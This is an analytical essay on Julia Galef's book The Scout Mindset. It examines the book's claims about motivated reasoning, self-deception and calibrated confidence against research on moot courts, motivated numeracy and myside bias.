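# Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset: its claims, evidence and reception

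## What is the scout mindset, and where did the idea come from?

*The Scout Mindset: Why Some People See Things Clearly and Others Don't* is a popular book on reasoning by the American writer and podcaster Julia Galef. Portfolio, a division of Penguin, published it in April 2021. Scout mindset is Galef's name for the motivation to see things as they are and not as one wishes they were. Its opposite, soldier mindset, is reasoning that defends what a person already believes or wants to believe. Galef argues that people adopt soldier mindset more often than is good for them, and that teaching them logic will not help much unless they also want to find out the truth.

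### From workshops to motivation

Galef took a degree in statistics at Columbia University and later gave up a doctoral programme in economics. In 2010 she and the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci launched *Rationally Speaking*, a podcast about reasoning and scepticism; according to EA Forum's *Julia Galef*, she became its sole host in 2015. In 2012 she moved from New York to Berkeley to help found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills in workshops. Benjamin Wallace (2021), in *58 minutes with … Julia Galef*, a profile for *New York* magazine, places CFAR in the early days of the rationalist community, the network of writers and readers who formed around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong to study how to reason better. Over several days, participants learned techniques such as "goal factoring", which breaks a goal into smaller pieces, and "paired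 debugging", in which two people look for each other's blind spots. Galef left in 2016 to write the book. (Walter Foley, in *Seeking Higher Ground*, a review for *Root Quarterly*, dates CFAR to 2009, but that is the year Galef gives for the start of her own work on reasoning.)

Galef told Spencer Greenberg (2021), in *Scout and Soldier Mindsets*, an episode of his podcast, that she began her workshops with the naive belief that people would reason better once they learned about cognitive biases and logical fallacies. Several years of teaching persuaded her that lack of knowledge wasn't the main obstacle. People who know the fallacies point them out in opponents' arguments on internet forums but seldom look for them in their own, and a clever person can build a seemingly airtight case for a decision they already meant to make. She writes in the book's introduction that knowing how to reason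 "wasn't the cure-all I thought it was". According to a review in the magazine Skeptic, she compares this to fitness, which doesn't improve just from reading about exercise.

In the interview, Galef supports this judgement with her own observations as a practitioner, and she cites no trial comparing people who completed a bias course with people who never took one. She calls knowledge of logic and bias necessary but not sufficient, so her view allows that workshops like CFAR's could help people who already want the truth.

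### Two questions and two kinds of goal

The book builds on an older idea from psychology called motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered, usually unconsciously, by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Galef uses "soldier mindset" as a plainer name for it and defines it with two questions borrowed from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people want a claim to be true, they ask, in effect, "Can I believe this?" and look for a reason to accept it. When they want it to be false, they ask "Must I believe this?" and look for a reason to reject it. The first standard is easy to meet because almost any claim has some support, while the second is hard to meet because almost any body of evidence has a flaw.

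An experiment by Dawson, Gilovich and Regan at Cornell University, reported in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (2002), shows how much the choice of question matters. The researchers gave 44 undergraduates a questionnaire about how strong and changeable their emotions were, and told each student whether they had scored high or low. The students then had to test the hypothesis that, in a group of monks and rabbis, everyone with a low score (or, for other students, a high score) had died early. Four cards stood for four of these men, with the score on one side and an early or late death on the other. The visible sides read "low", "high", "early death" and "late death", and the students had to pick the two cards that would test the hypothesis.

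If the rule concerns low scorers, the right cards are "low" and "late death", because only a low scorer who died late can disprove it. Most people overlook the second card. Among students whose own score was not linked to early death, 10 percent solved the puzzle, compared with 46 percent of those who had just read that people like themselves die young. The second group had no better training in logic, but they wanted the rule to be false, so they looked for the exception. The sample was small, but the gap was wide, which suggests that soldier mindset isn't simply bad thinking. Asking "Must I believe this?" can lead to excellent reasoning, but it becomes a problem when people ask it only about claims they dislike.

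Galef also draws on Ziva Kunda's (1990) research review, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, which distinguishes two kinds of motive. A person with a directional goal wants to reach a particular conclusion, while a person with an accuracy goal wants to reach the right one, whatever it is. Galef's soldier has a directional goal and her scout has an accuracy goal. In the book, she uses the psychologists' terms, "directionally motivated" and "accuracy motivated" reasoning, alongside her own.

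Kunda also proposed that people with a directional goal try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer, rather than simply deciding to believe what suits them. They search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want. Because they do not notice that this search is one-sided, they keep what Kunda, following earlier researchers, calls an "illusion of objectivity". For example, someone who hopes to do well at university remembers past successes more readily than past failures, and takes this record as good evidence that they will do well. When people cannot build a respectable case, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

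A disputed foul in a football match illustrates both goals. A fan looks for reasons the call was wrong when the referee penalises the fan's own team, but applauds without asking for a replay when the referee penalises the other side. An official who reviews the same two tackles on video, with no stake in the result, wants only to make the right call and scrutinises both equally, though the official may know the rules no better than the fan.

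Kunda's review partly supports Galef's emphasis on motivation. In several experiments, people who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In others, urging or paying people to be accurate had no effect. Kunda concluded that wanting to be right helps only when people already have a better method, recognise it as better and can recall it when they need it. In one study, wanting to be right made judgements worse because participants thought harder and gave weight to irrelevant information. The workshop curriculum therefore still matters, which is consistent with Galef's phrase "necessary but not sufficient".

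### The Dreyfus case

Galef first brought the two mindsets to a large audience in February 2016 with a TEDxPSU talk, *Why you think you're right -- even if you're wrong*. The talk runs under twelve minutes and has drawn more than eight million views on TED's site. She asks the audience to imagine a soldier in battle, whose reflexes are to protect his own side and defeat the enemy, and a scout, who goes out to map the ground. The scout may hope to find a bridge across the river, but above all he wants to know whether one is there. An army needs both, but Galef argues that good judgement depends mostly on which mindset a person is in at the time.

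Galef's example is the Dreyfus affair. In 1894, officers of the French general staff pieced together a torn-up memo from a wastepaper basket and realised that someone in their ranks was selling military secrets to Germany. They soon suspected Alfred Dreyfus, who had a spotless record and no apparent motive but was the only Jewish officer of his rank in a deeply antisemitic army. The officers compared his handwriting with the memo and declared a match, though outside experts were much less sure. When they searched his apartment and found nothing, they concluded that he had been cunning enough to hide the evidence. They learned from his teachers that he had studied foreign languages and had a good memory, and took the first as a sign that he wanted to conspire with foreign governments and the second as something a spy would need. A court convicted him, and the army tore the insignia from his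 uniform, broke his sword and sent him to Devil's Island for life.

The book adds that when a second handwriting expert contradicted the first, the investigators discovered that the second had connections to Jewish bankers and set his opinion aside, as Jon Hersey recounts in Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* (2022). In both versions Galef insists that the officers were not framing a man they knew to be innocent. They thought they were following the evidence, but they could not see that they would have interpreted any finding against Dreyfus. They would have treated incriminating papers in his apartment as proof of guilt, and when they found none, they took that as proof of his cunning.

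Colonel Georges Picquart also believed Dreyfus was guilty, and he shared the army's antisemitism. According to a *Book Review* on the discussion forum The Motte, his superiors had asked him to gather more evidence against Dreyfus in case anyone questioned the conviction. He found that the spying had continued after Dreyfus went to prison, and that another officer's handwriting matched the memo much more closely. When he reported this, his superiors either did not care or argued that a second spy must have learned to imitate Dreyfus's handwriting. Picquart pursued the case for ten years, some of them in prison for disloyalty, until Dreyfus was cleared. Galef acknowledges that Picquart's antisemitism makes him an awkward hero, but she thinks it makes his conduct more admirable, because he had the same reasons for bias as his colleagues but cared more about the truth.

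Galef's explanation for why he managed it when they did not is "emotional", according to Amara's transcript of the talk. Scouts are curious, she says. They enjoy new information and are intrigued by whatever contradicts their expectations. They think it virtuous to test a belief and do not see changing one's mind as weakness. They are also "grounded", meaning that their self-worth does not depend on being right about any given topic. Galef says that these traits have little correlation with IQ and that researchers have found they predict good judgement.

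The Dreyfus story clearly illustrates Galef's two mindsets, but it doesn't show that temperament matters more than intelligence. Picquart found evidence that the first investigators never had, so he is better compared with the superiors who dismissed his report. They had the same evidence he did, and ability seems a poor explanation for how differently they reacted to it. But those who had prosecuted Dreyfus had their own verdict to protect as well as their prejudice, and nobody measured anyone's curiosity or intelligence. Galef's claim about temperament therefore depends on research that she mentions in her talk but doesn't name.

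### From the talk to the book

Galef ends the talk by urging people to feel proud instead of ashamed when they notice a mistake, and intrigued instead of defensive when evidence goes against a belief. She does not explain how to do this, or why someone who is comfortable as a soldier should want to. She tries to answer both questions in the book, where she describes her approach as having three prongs. First, she tries to persuade readers that truth does not conflict with their other goals, which means taking seriously the comfort and social standing that people get from fooling themselves. Second, she offers tools for seeing more clearly, including thought experiments that expose a double standard. Third, she emphasizes the emotional rewards of facing facts. She spent five years writing the book, and told Greenberg that its argument changed a good deal as she wrestled with objections.

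Scott Alexander remarks in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten that by 2021 books about cognitive bias were a crowded genre, a decade past its peak. Andy Matuschak, in his reading notes, *The Scout Mindset*, thinks Galef's book stands out because it traces motivated reasoning to emotions and attitudes, while other writers on rationality often assume that people will think clearly once someone has explained their biases to them.

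Galef told Greenberg that everyone is a mixture of soldier and scout, and that the balance shifts with the day and the subject, although the book's subtitle, with its "some people" and "others", suggests two types of people. A person looking up the address of an appointment is a scout without trying, because the right answer is immediately useful and no wrong answer is tempting. In politics, a correct opinion brings its holder almost no direct benefit, while sharing the opinion of one's own side brings approval. Deciding whether to leave a partner falls in between. The truth matters a great deal, but so does the wish to avoid a painful conversation, and people go back and forth between scout and soldier. Being a scrupulous scout at work therefore doesn't prevent someone from being a soldier at the family dinner table.

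The book has five parts, which the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* on the LessWrong forum follows chapter by chapter. In Part I, Galef makes the case for scout mindset and explores what people are protecting when they are in soldier mindset. Part II is about noticing one's own bias and judging how sure to be. In Part III, she argues that people can cope, stay motivated and influence others without deceiving themselves. Part IV is about changing one's mind, and Part V is about beliefs that have become part of a person's identity.

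### Is reasoning a kind of combat?

In the first chapter, Galef cites everyday language as evidence of how common soldier mindset is. She writes that people talk about beliefs as if they were military positions or fortresses. They describe beliefs as deep-rooted, well-grounded or resting on solid foundations, and they talk of poking holes in an opponent's argument or shooting it down. In this language, changing one's mind is surrender, and admitting, granting or conceding a point is letting the enemy inside the walls.

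In *Julia Galef's The Scout Mindset*, a largely friendly review, Freddie deBoer went through this list and found very few military terms. He says that "firm", "strong" and "secure" are ordinary adjectives, that roots belong to plants, and that all buildings have foundations. He accepts "shoot down" and "knock-down" as military, and "poke holes" out of charity, but not "admit", "grant", "allow" or "abandon". He argues that when soldiers use such words, they have borrowed them from everyday speech, so Galef has the metaphor backwards. A commenter on the review proposed the family home as a better image, since it has roots and foundations and people also defend it.

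DeBoer is right about most of the list but a little hard on the rest. He passes over "surrender" and "indefensible", which are clearly military, and "undermined", which he considers too general to help Galef, once meant digging beneath a wall to bring it down. Nearly all the words that survive his objection describe a dispute with another person, while the words for simply holding a belief are about roots and buildings. People do speak of argument as war, as George Lakoff and Mark Johnson famously observed in *Metaphors We Live By*, but this vocabulary is poor support for the claim Galef needs to establish, that people also reason defensively when they are alone with the evidence.

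Galef's argument does not depend on the scout and soldier metaphor. The Cornell students who spotted the exception to a frightening rule were not arguing against anyone, and Kunda explains the lopsided memory search without mentioning soldiers. DeBoer noticed that the terms "scout" and "soldier" disappear from the book for long stretches, but he still found its lessons clear. The terms have succeeded as labels. The reviewer in Skeptic gave the pair a place "among the pantheon of cognitive metaphors", and Greenberg told Galef that he used the idea constantly before he had read the book. The labels are easier to remember than "directional goal" and "accuracy goal". They also bias readers slightly toward the scout, since few who have just read about the officers of the French general staff will want to side with the soldier.

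## Does self-deception help people live, work and lead?

Self-deception means holding a false or inflated belief because it is comforting or useful. Galef devotes the book's second chapter to the benefits people get from it, and she doesn't attribute it to stupidity. Her case for the scout mindset depends on showing that people can get most or all of these benefits without deceiving themselves.

### What the soldier protects

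Galef lists six motives for soldier mindset, three of them emotional: comfort, self-esteem and morale. People seek comfort when they push away an unpleasant thought. Pessimism can also provide comfort, since someone who decides a situation is hopeless can stop worrying about it. People protect their self-esteem with beliefs that excuse their failures. In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, the economist Arnold Kling gives the example of a person who struggles with a foreign language and concludes that foreign languages don't matter. Morale is the drive to do something hard, such as founding a company, and many people think founders need to be certain of success.

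The other three motives, persuasion, image and belonging, are social. The Motte's *Book Review* retells Galef's example of persuasion, Lyndon Johnson, who would argue a position passionately and repeatedly until he believed it. He used to say, "What convinces is conviction." People concerned with their image choose beliefs the way they choose clothes, for the impression they give, a comparison Galef takes from the economist Robin Hanson. People who want to belong share the beliefs of their group, especially if it expels heretics.

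If self-deception has these benefits, people may already use about the right amount of it. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this "rational irrationality", meaning that people are inaccurate just often enough to serve their other goals without doing their judgement much harm. Galef admitted to Greenberg that if this were true, she would have little to offer her readers. She thinks it is false because the biases that spoil people's other decisions also spoil their decisions about how much to deceive themselves.

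Her main example is present bias, giving immediate rewards too much weight. A person who decides they were right all along feels better at once, while a person who admits a mistake feels worse now but benefits later by not repeating it. Galef compares this to eating a cupcake on a diet. People also overlook the value of practice. Admitting an error about national politics brings little direct benefit, but she argues that it builds a habit that will matter when the error concerns their business or marriage. People also overestimate how much honesty will hurt them socially.

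Self-deception also has effects that are hard to foresee, because one false belief can require others to protect it. Galef imagines a man who, to feel better about his looks, convinces himself that he is more attractive than he is. He then has to explain why women turn him down, so he decides that women are shallow and only want rich men. When his friends disagree, he decides that they are just repeating what is socially acceptable, and he comes to distrust them.

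Galef's last reason is that human instincts "evolved in a different world, one better suited to the soldier". People once had to make the best of the life, skills and social group they were born into. Today they can change careers, towns or religions, so an accurate view of their options is more useful. This is plausible for social beliefs but less so for practical ones, since a hunter who looked for game in the wrong place went hungry in any era. Galef told Greenberg that she is wary of evolutionary arguments because they are hard to prove. She says her thesis depends only on the fact that defending one's own side feels good.

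Together, these arguments give good reason to expect that people deceive themselves too much, but they don't show by how much, or that everyone does. Galef's conclusion is similarly modest. She told the physicist Sean Carroll in Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality* that she has never heard an adequate defence of the claim that everyone is always better off being rational. She argues only that most people would benefit from seeking somewhat more truth than they do by default.

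### Happiness

Many psychologists and writers think people need some illusions to stay happy. Quillette notes that Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel-winning psychologist, credited motivated reasoning with making people more resilient. Carol Tavris and Elliot Aronson wrote a book against self-justification, *Mistakes Were Made (But Not by Me)*, yet concluded that without any of it people would torture themselves with regret.

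Galef mainly objects to how psychologists measure self-deception in the research behind this view. Some give people questionnaires about whether they ever get angry, or whether they always know why they like things. The researchers assume everyone has certain common faults, so they count a person who denies them as self-deceived. If the people who deny the most faults also report the most happiness, the researchers conclude that self-deception makes people happy. But some people really are even-tempered, and they may be happy for that reason. Researchers can't use the questionnaire to tell them apart from people who are fooling themselves, because it doesn't check anyone's answers against their behavior.

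The same problem affects any study that treats a high opinion of oneself as an illusion. Suppose two students each rate their own reasoning at eight out of ten, but one scores near the top of a reasoning test and the other near the bottom. Only the second is mistaken. A researcher who records only their self-ratings and their happiness may find that confident people are happier, but cannot tell whether being wrong helped. That would require using the test scores to compare people who think equally well of themselves but differ in ability. Even then, a cheerful mood might cause the high self-rating, so the researcher would also have to follow people over time.

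Galef finds flaws in this research but accepts that self-deception can cause happiness, writing that it "clearly can, in many cases." She objects to self-deception because it also damages judgement and because people have other ways to feel better.

When Galef came across a study claiming that soldier mindset makes people successful, she looked for flaws in its method and found plenty. She then asked herself, somewhat grudgingly, how she would have treated it if it had reached the opposite conclusion, and realised she would have put it in her book. She went back through the studies she had planned to cite, examined them just as closely, and dropped most of them. Dropping them is good evidence of her honesty, but it left the book with little research on whether scouts do better in life. As Foley observes, she relies mostly on arguments, analogies, historical examples and her own experience.

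Galef argues that people can comfort themselves without self-deception, and one of her examples is Steven Callahan, who lost his boat in the Atlantic in early 1982. He drifted for weeks on a raft, about 1,800 miles from the Caribbean islands he was trying to reach. Several times a day he had to make decisions that could kill him, such as whether to fire one of his few flares at a distant ship or save it for a closer one. Galef writes that he held off despair without distorting the facts. He counted his blessings, reminded himself that he was doing everything he could, and accepted that he might die. The Motte's reviewer asks how many other sailors did the same and drowned. Callahan's survival can't show that his attitude saved him, but his story supports the narrower point that a person can face terrible odds honestly and still function.

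Galef recommends the same approach for everyday troubles. She once spent a week convincing herself that she didn't need to apologise to a friend, on the grounds that the friend probably hadn't noticed or had already forgiven her. Then she worked out what she would say if she had to apologise. Once the apology seemed bearable, she could see that she owed one. She also suggests looking for a silver lining, turning to a different goal, or remembering that things could be worse. None of these requires a false belief. A person who loses a job can be glad of the chance to try something new without pretending that losing it was for the best.

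The journalist Shankar Vedantam takes the opposing view. He told McKinsey's *Author Talks* that he was disturbed to find that certain self-deceptions help people in many areas of life. He thinks it helps to have "slightly delusional views" of one's partner, children and parents, because people who idealize their family are happier with them. Galef's best reply is that people often confuse a delusion with a choice of focus. A husband who focuses on his wife's kindness rather than her untidiness believes nothing false. But this reply does not cover a husband who sincerely believes that his wife is the funniest woman in town. He is probably wrong, and it is hard to see how the mistake harms him. Galef could only say that such beliefs sometimes have wider effects, and that nobody can predict which ones will.

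### A bet worth taking

Entrepreneurs often say that founders must believe they will succeed. A venture capitalist told Greenberg that anything short of complete belief "never works". Galef calls this view the self-belief model of motivation. She proposes that people instead ask whether a project is a bet worth taking.

The answer depends on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Galef gives the example of a die that pays $1,000 on a six and costs $1 on any other number. The player loses five times out of six but gains about $166 per roll on average, so it makes sense to play while expecting to lose any given roll.

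Suppose a venture has a 30 percent chance of returning five times the money put in, and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 times the stake, so the bet is a good one. A founder who believes the chance is 90 percent will calculate 4.5 times the stake. This illusion doesn't change the decision to go ahead, and it may even make the founder more eager, but it does harm when the founder decides how much to risk.

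The Kelly criterion, a standard formula for sizing repeated bets, shows how large the difference can be. It gives the share of one's money to stake as (*bp* − *q*) / *b*, where *p* is the chance of winning, *q* the chance of losing and *b* the profit on each dollar staked, here four dollars. A realist with $10,000 in savings who puts the chance of winning at 30 percent would stake 12.5 percent, or $1,250. An optimist with the same savings who puts it at 90 percent would stake 87.5 percent, or $8,750. The venture fails seven times out of ten, which leaves the realist with $8,750 for another attempt and the optimist with $1,250.

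Galef says an accurate picture of the odds helps people choose between goals, adapt their plans and decide how much to stake. Shellye Archambeau, for example, had set out to run a major technology company, but when the dot-com bubble burst, experienced executives flooded Silicon Valley. Archambeau saw that her chances had fallen and stopped insisting on a leading company. She became chief executive of Zaplet, which was nearly bankrupt, and built it into MetricStream, a company worth over $400 million by the time Galef wrote. Galef also reassures readers that if they keep making good bets, their wins and losses will mostly even out, but this is true only for people who stake little enough to survive a losing streak.

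Her best-known examples are Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. Bezos estimated that about 10 percent of internet startups succeeded, adjusted upward for his own talent and idea, and gave Amazon about a 30 percent chance. He imagined himself at 80, looking back on a failed company, and decided he would be proud to have tried. Musk gave Tesla and SpaceX about a 10 percent chance each. He reasoned that failure wouldn't ruin him, and that even a failed Tesla might stop people thinking of electric cars as golf carts.

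These cases refute the claim that founders must be certain of success to build a great company. They don't show that realism makes success more likely, because founders who gave honest odds and then failed rarely get interviewed about their thinking. They also don't show that either man's estimate was accurate. Greenberg pointed out that Musk's figures implied only a 1% chance that both his ventures would succeed, if the two were independent. Galef agreed that Musk may have been underconfident. That would make him a poor example of a well-calibrated scout, but he would still show that someone can work hard without expecting to win.

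In 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, the billionaire founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, seemed to belong on the same list. He had reportedly put his own chances of success at 20 to 25 percent. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A founder can estimate his odds sensibly and still steal from his customers, so the case does not refute Galef's argument. But it shows that a list of admired founders depends heavily on when it is written, and that a modest forecast reveals little about a person's honesty in other matters.

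Carroll raised a different worry with Galef, that people who keep questioning their plans will never act. She replied that scout mindset is about how people decide what to believe, and that a founder can settle on a plan, carry it out and review it at the next quarterly meeting or when sales drop unexpectedly. She also acknowledged to Greenberg that deadlines, recent successes and the latest emergency, rather than expected value, keep people going on an ordinary working day. She thinks calculating expected value matters when people decide whether to take a risk, and later when they judge whether they chose well.

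### Confidence and persuasion

A founder must also convince other people. Galef used to think this forced a choice between honesty and influence, but changed her mind while researching the book. She distinguishes epistemic confidence, or how sure a person is that a claim is true, from social confidence, or how self-assured a person appears among others. Posture, tone and a readiness to take charge signal social confidence. Galef argues that people judge leaders mainly by these signs and care much less about how certain the leaders claim to be.

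Benjamin Franklin had plenty of social confidence but trained himself to avoid words like "certainly" and "undoubtedly", because he noticed that people resisted his arguments when he used them. Bezos told early investors that there was about a 70 percent chance they would lose their money. Galef looked for accounts of why they invested anyway and found that they mentioned his energy, his passion and his knowledge of the market. This is suggestive, but the accounts come only from people who invested and leave out anyone put off by the 70 percent figure. Venture investors also expect most of their bets to fail, so they may tolerate doubt better than voters or employees do.

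Galef also cites studies of how people react to uncertainty. According to the *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, she concludes that people lose trust in an adviser who seems unsure because of inexperience, but not in one who explains that the matter is unpredictable. A doctor who says "I've never seen this before" worries a patient, but one who explains why a risk is hard to estimate, gives an informed estimate anyway and proposes a plan can seem competent despite being just as uncertain.

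Galef also cites a study of moot court, a competition in which law students argue a mock case before judges. In a passage that Kling quotes, she writes that students randomly assigned to one side become confident that their side is right, and that this confidence makes them "significantly less likely to win the case". She suggests that they may fail to prepare for the other side's arguments.

Her description closely fits *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* (Eigen and Listokin, 2012), which reports a survey of participants in moot court competitions at four American law schools over two years. The students overwhelmingly thought that the law favoured the side they had been given, and legal writing instructors judged that the more overconfident students performed worse. If this is the study Galef means, it supports her less firmly than she implies. The organisers randomly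 assigned only the sides, not the students' level of confidence, so weaker students may simply have been more overconfident. The students also answered the survey at the end of the competition, when some may have been consoling themselves for a poor performance.

The bias itself is much better established. Spamann (2020) collected predictions from 391 students at two leading law schools who had just argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case on insider trading (*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*). More than half of those assigned to argue for the government predicted that it would win, compared with less than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant. Students who played judges fell in between. In most of the classes, students had received their roles no more than 40 minutes earlier. Spamann reminded some students that they were no longer advocates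 and should answer as neutral observers, but the reminder had no detectable effect.

This result is awkward for Galef in one respect, because reading a case from one side may be enough to distort a person's judgement, whatever they want to believe. Spamann avoids the term "motivated reasoning" because in studies like these the bias persists after the role ends, when people no longer have a reason to want their side to win. If one-sided reading is enough, Kunda's point that wanting to be accurate won't help without a better method applies here too. Spamann describes a method that worked in earlier experiments. Students playing the two parties in a dispute overestimated their own cases and often failed to settle, but when Babcock and colleagues asked them to write down the weaknesses of their case before negotiating, both the bias and the deadlock disappeared. That is stronger evidence for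 Galef's practical advice than the moot court study, because the researchers changed how people thought and then observed a better result.

Still, seeing clearly won't always help an advocate. A lawyer who knows a case is weak may prepare better answers, but may also sound less convinced in front of a jury. Galef's best reply is that much of an advocate's work happens before any speech. A lawyer who has talked themselves into believing in a weak case won't know to advise the client to settle.

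### Crowds and groups

A reviewer for Inside Higher Ed, in the column "Confessions of a Community College Dean", accepts that leaders can combine self-assurance with honest doubt. A mayor, for example, can say that nobody knows when the next hurricane will come but that the town will get through it together. But the reviewer objects that Galef doesn't consider what followers want. Frightened people often crave certainty, and demagogues win elections by supplying it. Simple stories of "us and them" persist because they meet other needs, so an honest leader who ignores this craving may lose to a dishonest one.

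Galef could answer that demagogues don't have to believe what they tell the public. Someone who claims false certainty while reading the polls carefully is deceiving others, and may be an excellent scout in private. The success of demagogues therefore doesn't show that leaders benefit from deceiving themselves. But Galef also tells readers that they can inspire people without lying to others, and the reviewer's objection holds against that claim. Bezos shows that an honest leader can win support, but he wasn't competing with someone who promised the same investors a sure thing.

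Kling accepts that doubting oneself may be good for an individual, but he suspects that groups survive by rewarding loyalty and stifling dissent, at least up to a point. A society in which "anything goes" could lose to one that demands sacrifice from its members. This would explain why soldier mindset is so hard to give up even if it serves individuals badly.

Galef's best answer would be that a group can demand loyalty to its goals without demanding agreement about the facts. She gives the example of Intel, which was losing to Japanese competitors in memory chips. Its executives admitted to one another that they probably couldn't win, and moved the company into microprocessors, where it prospered. They remained committed to Intel throughout. But a company can do this more easily than a church or a nation, because its members share a goal that doesn't depend on any particular belief about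 its products. Kling's objection still holds for groups united by a shared belief, because members who question that belief may weaken the group even when they are right.

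## How can people catch their own bias and judge how sure to be?

A reader who accepts that self-deception does more harm than good still has to notice when they are doing it. Galef thinks people seldom notice, because almost everyone already believes they are a scout.

### Signs of a scout

People who feel dispassionate often take this as proof that they are being fair, so they check their opinions less. Galef's example, quoted in the Motte's *Book Review*, is the physicist Lawrence Krauss. He defended his friend Jeffrey Epstein by saying that, as a scientist, he judged things on empirical evidence, and that he had only ever seen women aged 19 to 23 around Epstein. Galef answers that Krauss simply trusted his friend more than he trusted the accusers and the investigators.

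She asks readers to look at what they have done rather than how they feel. The *Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"* lists her questions, including whether you tell other people when you realise they were right. Abraham Lincoln did so in a letter to General Grant, whose plan he had thought a mistake until it won the Union an important city. She also asks whether you have ever acted on a criticism or promoted a critic, and whether you ever prove yourself wrong. The science writer Bethany Brookshire proved herself wrong after complaining online that men addressed her as "Ms." while women wrote "Dr." The post went viral. She then went through her old emails, found that men were more likely than women to write "Dr.", and published a correction.

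Galef also asks whether people take precautions against fooling themselves. She told The Jordan Harbinger Show about Karen Levy, who ran an anti-poverty nonprofit in Africa. Before a project began, Levy had everyone agree in writing on what would count as failure. Galef also asks whether people can name a critic of their beliefs or way of life whom they consider thoughtful, and whether they can remember being in soldier mindset. Because soldier mindset is the default, people who have never noticed it in themselves probably aren't looking for it.

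These questions are better than "Am I objective?", but people still have to answer them from memory. Kunda described how people search their memory one-sidedly, so someone who hopes to be a scout will easily recall the few times they admitted being wrong. Galef guards against this by asking for specific cases in which nobody forced them to admit it. Asking a colleague or a spouse would be a stricter check.

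### Does knowledge polarise people?

Galef also argues that being clever and well informed doesn't make someone a scout. She cites a survey by Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, who asked Americans about their politics and climate change. Among those who scored lowest on scientific intelligence, about 33 percent of both liberals and conservatives believed in human-caused warming. Nearly all liberals with the highest scores did, but only 20 percent of conservatives with such scores did. Galef reasons that if knowledge led people to the truth, the two groups would converge.

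The survey compared different people at one moment, so it can't show that learning pushed people's views further apart. People who know a lot of science may also follow politics closely and know what their own side thinks. An experiment by Kahan, Peters and colleagues (*Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, 2017) came closer to testing the idea. They asked 1,111 people what a small table of results showed. Some people saw results about a skin cream, and others saw results about gun control.

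The puzzle is hard because it requires comparing proportions, and the raw counts suggest the wrong answer. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates it with a version in which crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. In cities without it, crime rose in 107 and fell in 21. Crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and 84 percent of those without (107 of 128), so the cities with gun control did better. Many people instead compare 223 with 107 and conclude that gun control increases crime.

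People who were good with numbers solved the skin cream problem more often. They also did better on the gun control problem when the right answer suited their politics. When it didn't, their advantage vanished, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Many readers took this to mean that clever people use their intelligence to defend their side.

Most later studies have not found the same pattern. An Australian team did, but Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, found motivated reasoning that was no stronger among more numerate people. A large replication by Persson and colleagues (2021), with a preregistered analysis plan, did not reproduce the numeracy effect either, though other researchers class its results as mixed. Kahan and Peters responded to the early failed replications by arguing that small convenience samples could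 not settle the matter.

In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) addressed that objection. They recruited 2,355 Americans from a nationally representative panel, twice the original sample, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough. They kept the same numbers in the table and tested five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxes. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. But numeracy helped people just as much when they disliked the answer as when they liked it. On gun control, the bias was 19 points in the less numerate half and 2 points in the more numerate half. This is the reverse of Kahan's pattern, although the difference could be due to chance.

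The bias also depends on the topic and on how hard the calculation is. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns and found no gap between Democrats and Republicans. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (2025), Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues asked people whether Muslim prayer rooms raised or lowered support for extremism in German towns. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but printing the percentages in the table reduced it substantially. Some of what looks like motivated reasoning may therefore be people relying on their existing beliefs because the arithmetic takes too much effort.

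Galef is right that knowledge doesn't protect people from bias, since the numerate Americans in Stagnaro's study were as biased as everyone else. She also claims that people become more polarised on charged questions as they learn more. That claim has much weaker support than it seemed to have when she was writing, and now depends mainly on surveys like the one about climate.

### Are some people less biased than others?

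Keith Stanovich, a psychologist who has studied how people differ in their biases since the 1990s, reports in Quillette's *The Bias that Divides Us* (2020) that intelligent people are less prone to almost every well-known bias, such as overconfidence or being swayed by how a question is framed. The exception is myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own prior opinions. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence*, Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) found that it has very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. Stanovich thinks this misleads clever people, who are used to being less biased than others and assume the same is true of their politics.

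So far this agrees with Galef, but Stanovich's finding about open-mindedness is harder to reconcile with her argument. The nearest established measure of scout mindset is a questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", which asks people how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores on it predicted performance on 17 of 20 tests of rational thinking, even after allowing for cognitive ability. But the scores did not predict myside bias, which open-minded thinking is supposed to prevent. They call this "a very troubling finding".

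Newer results are more mixed. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, open-minded people at first appeared slightly more biased towards their own side, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for party. After that adjustment, people who scored higher on intellectual humility were slightly less biased, with a correlation of −0.17. In *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts*, students read arguments on both sides of a question. Those who already knew more about the subject divided their attention more evenly between the sides and afterwards produced a more balanced set of arguments. Both studies are correlational, but the second shows that knowledge can go with fairness as well as with partisanship.

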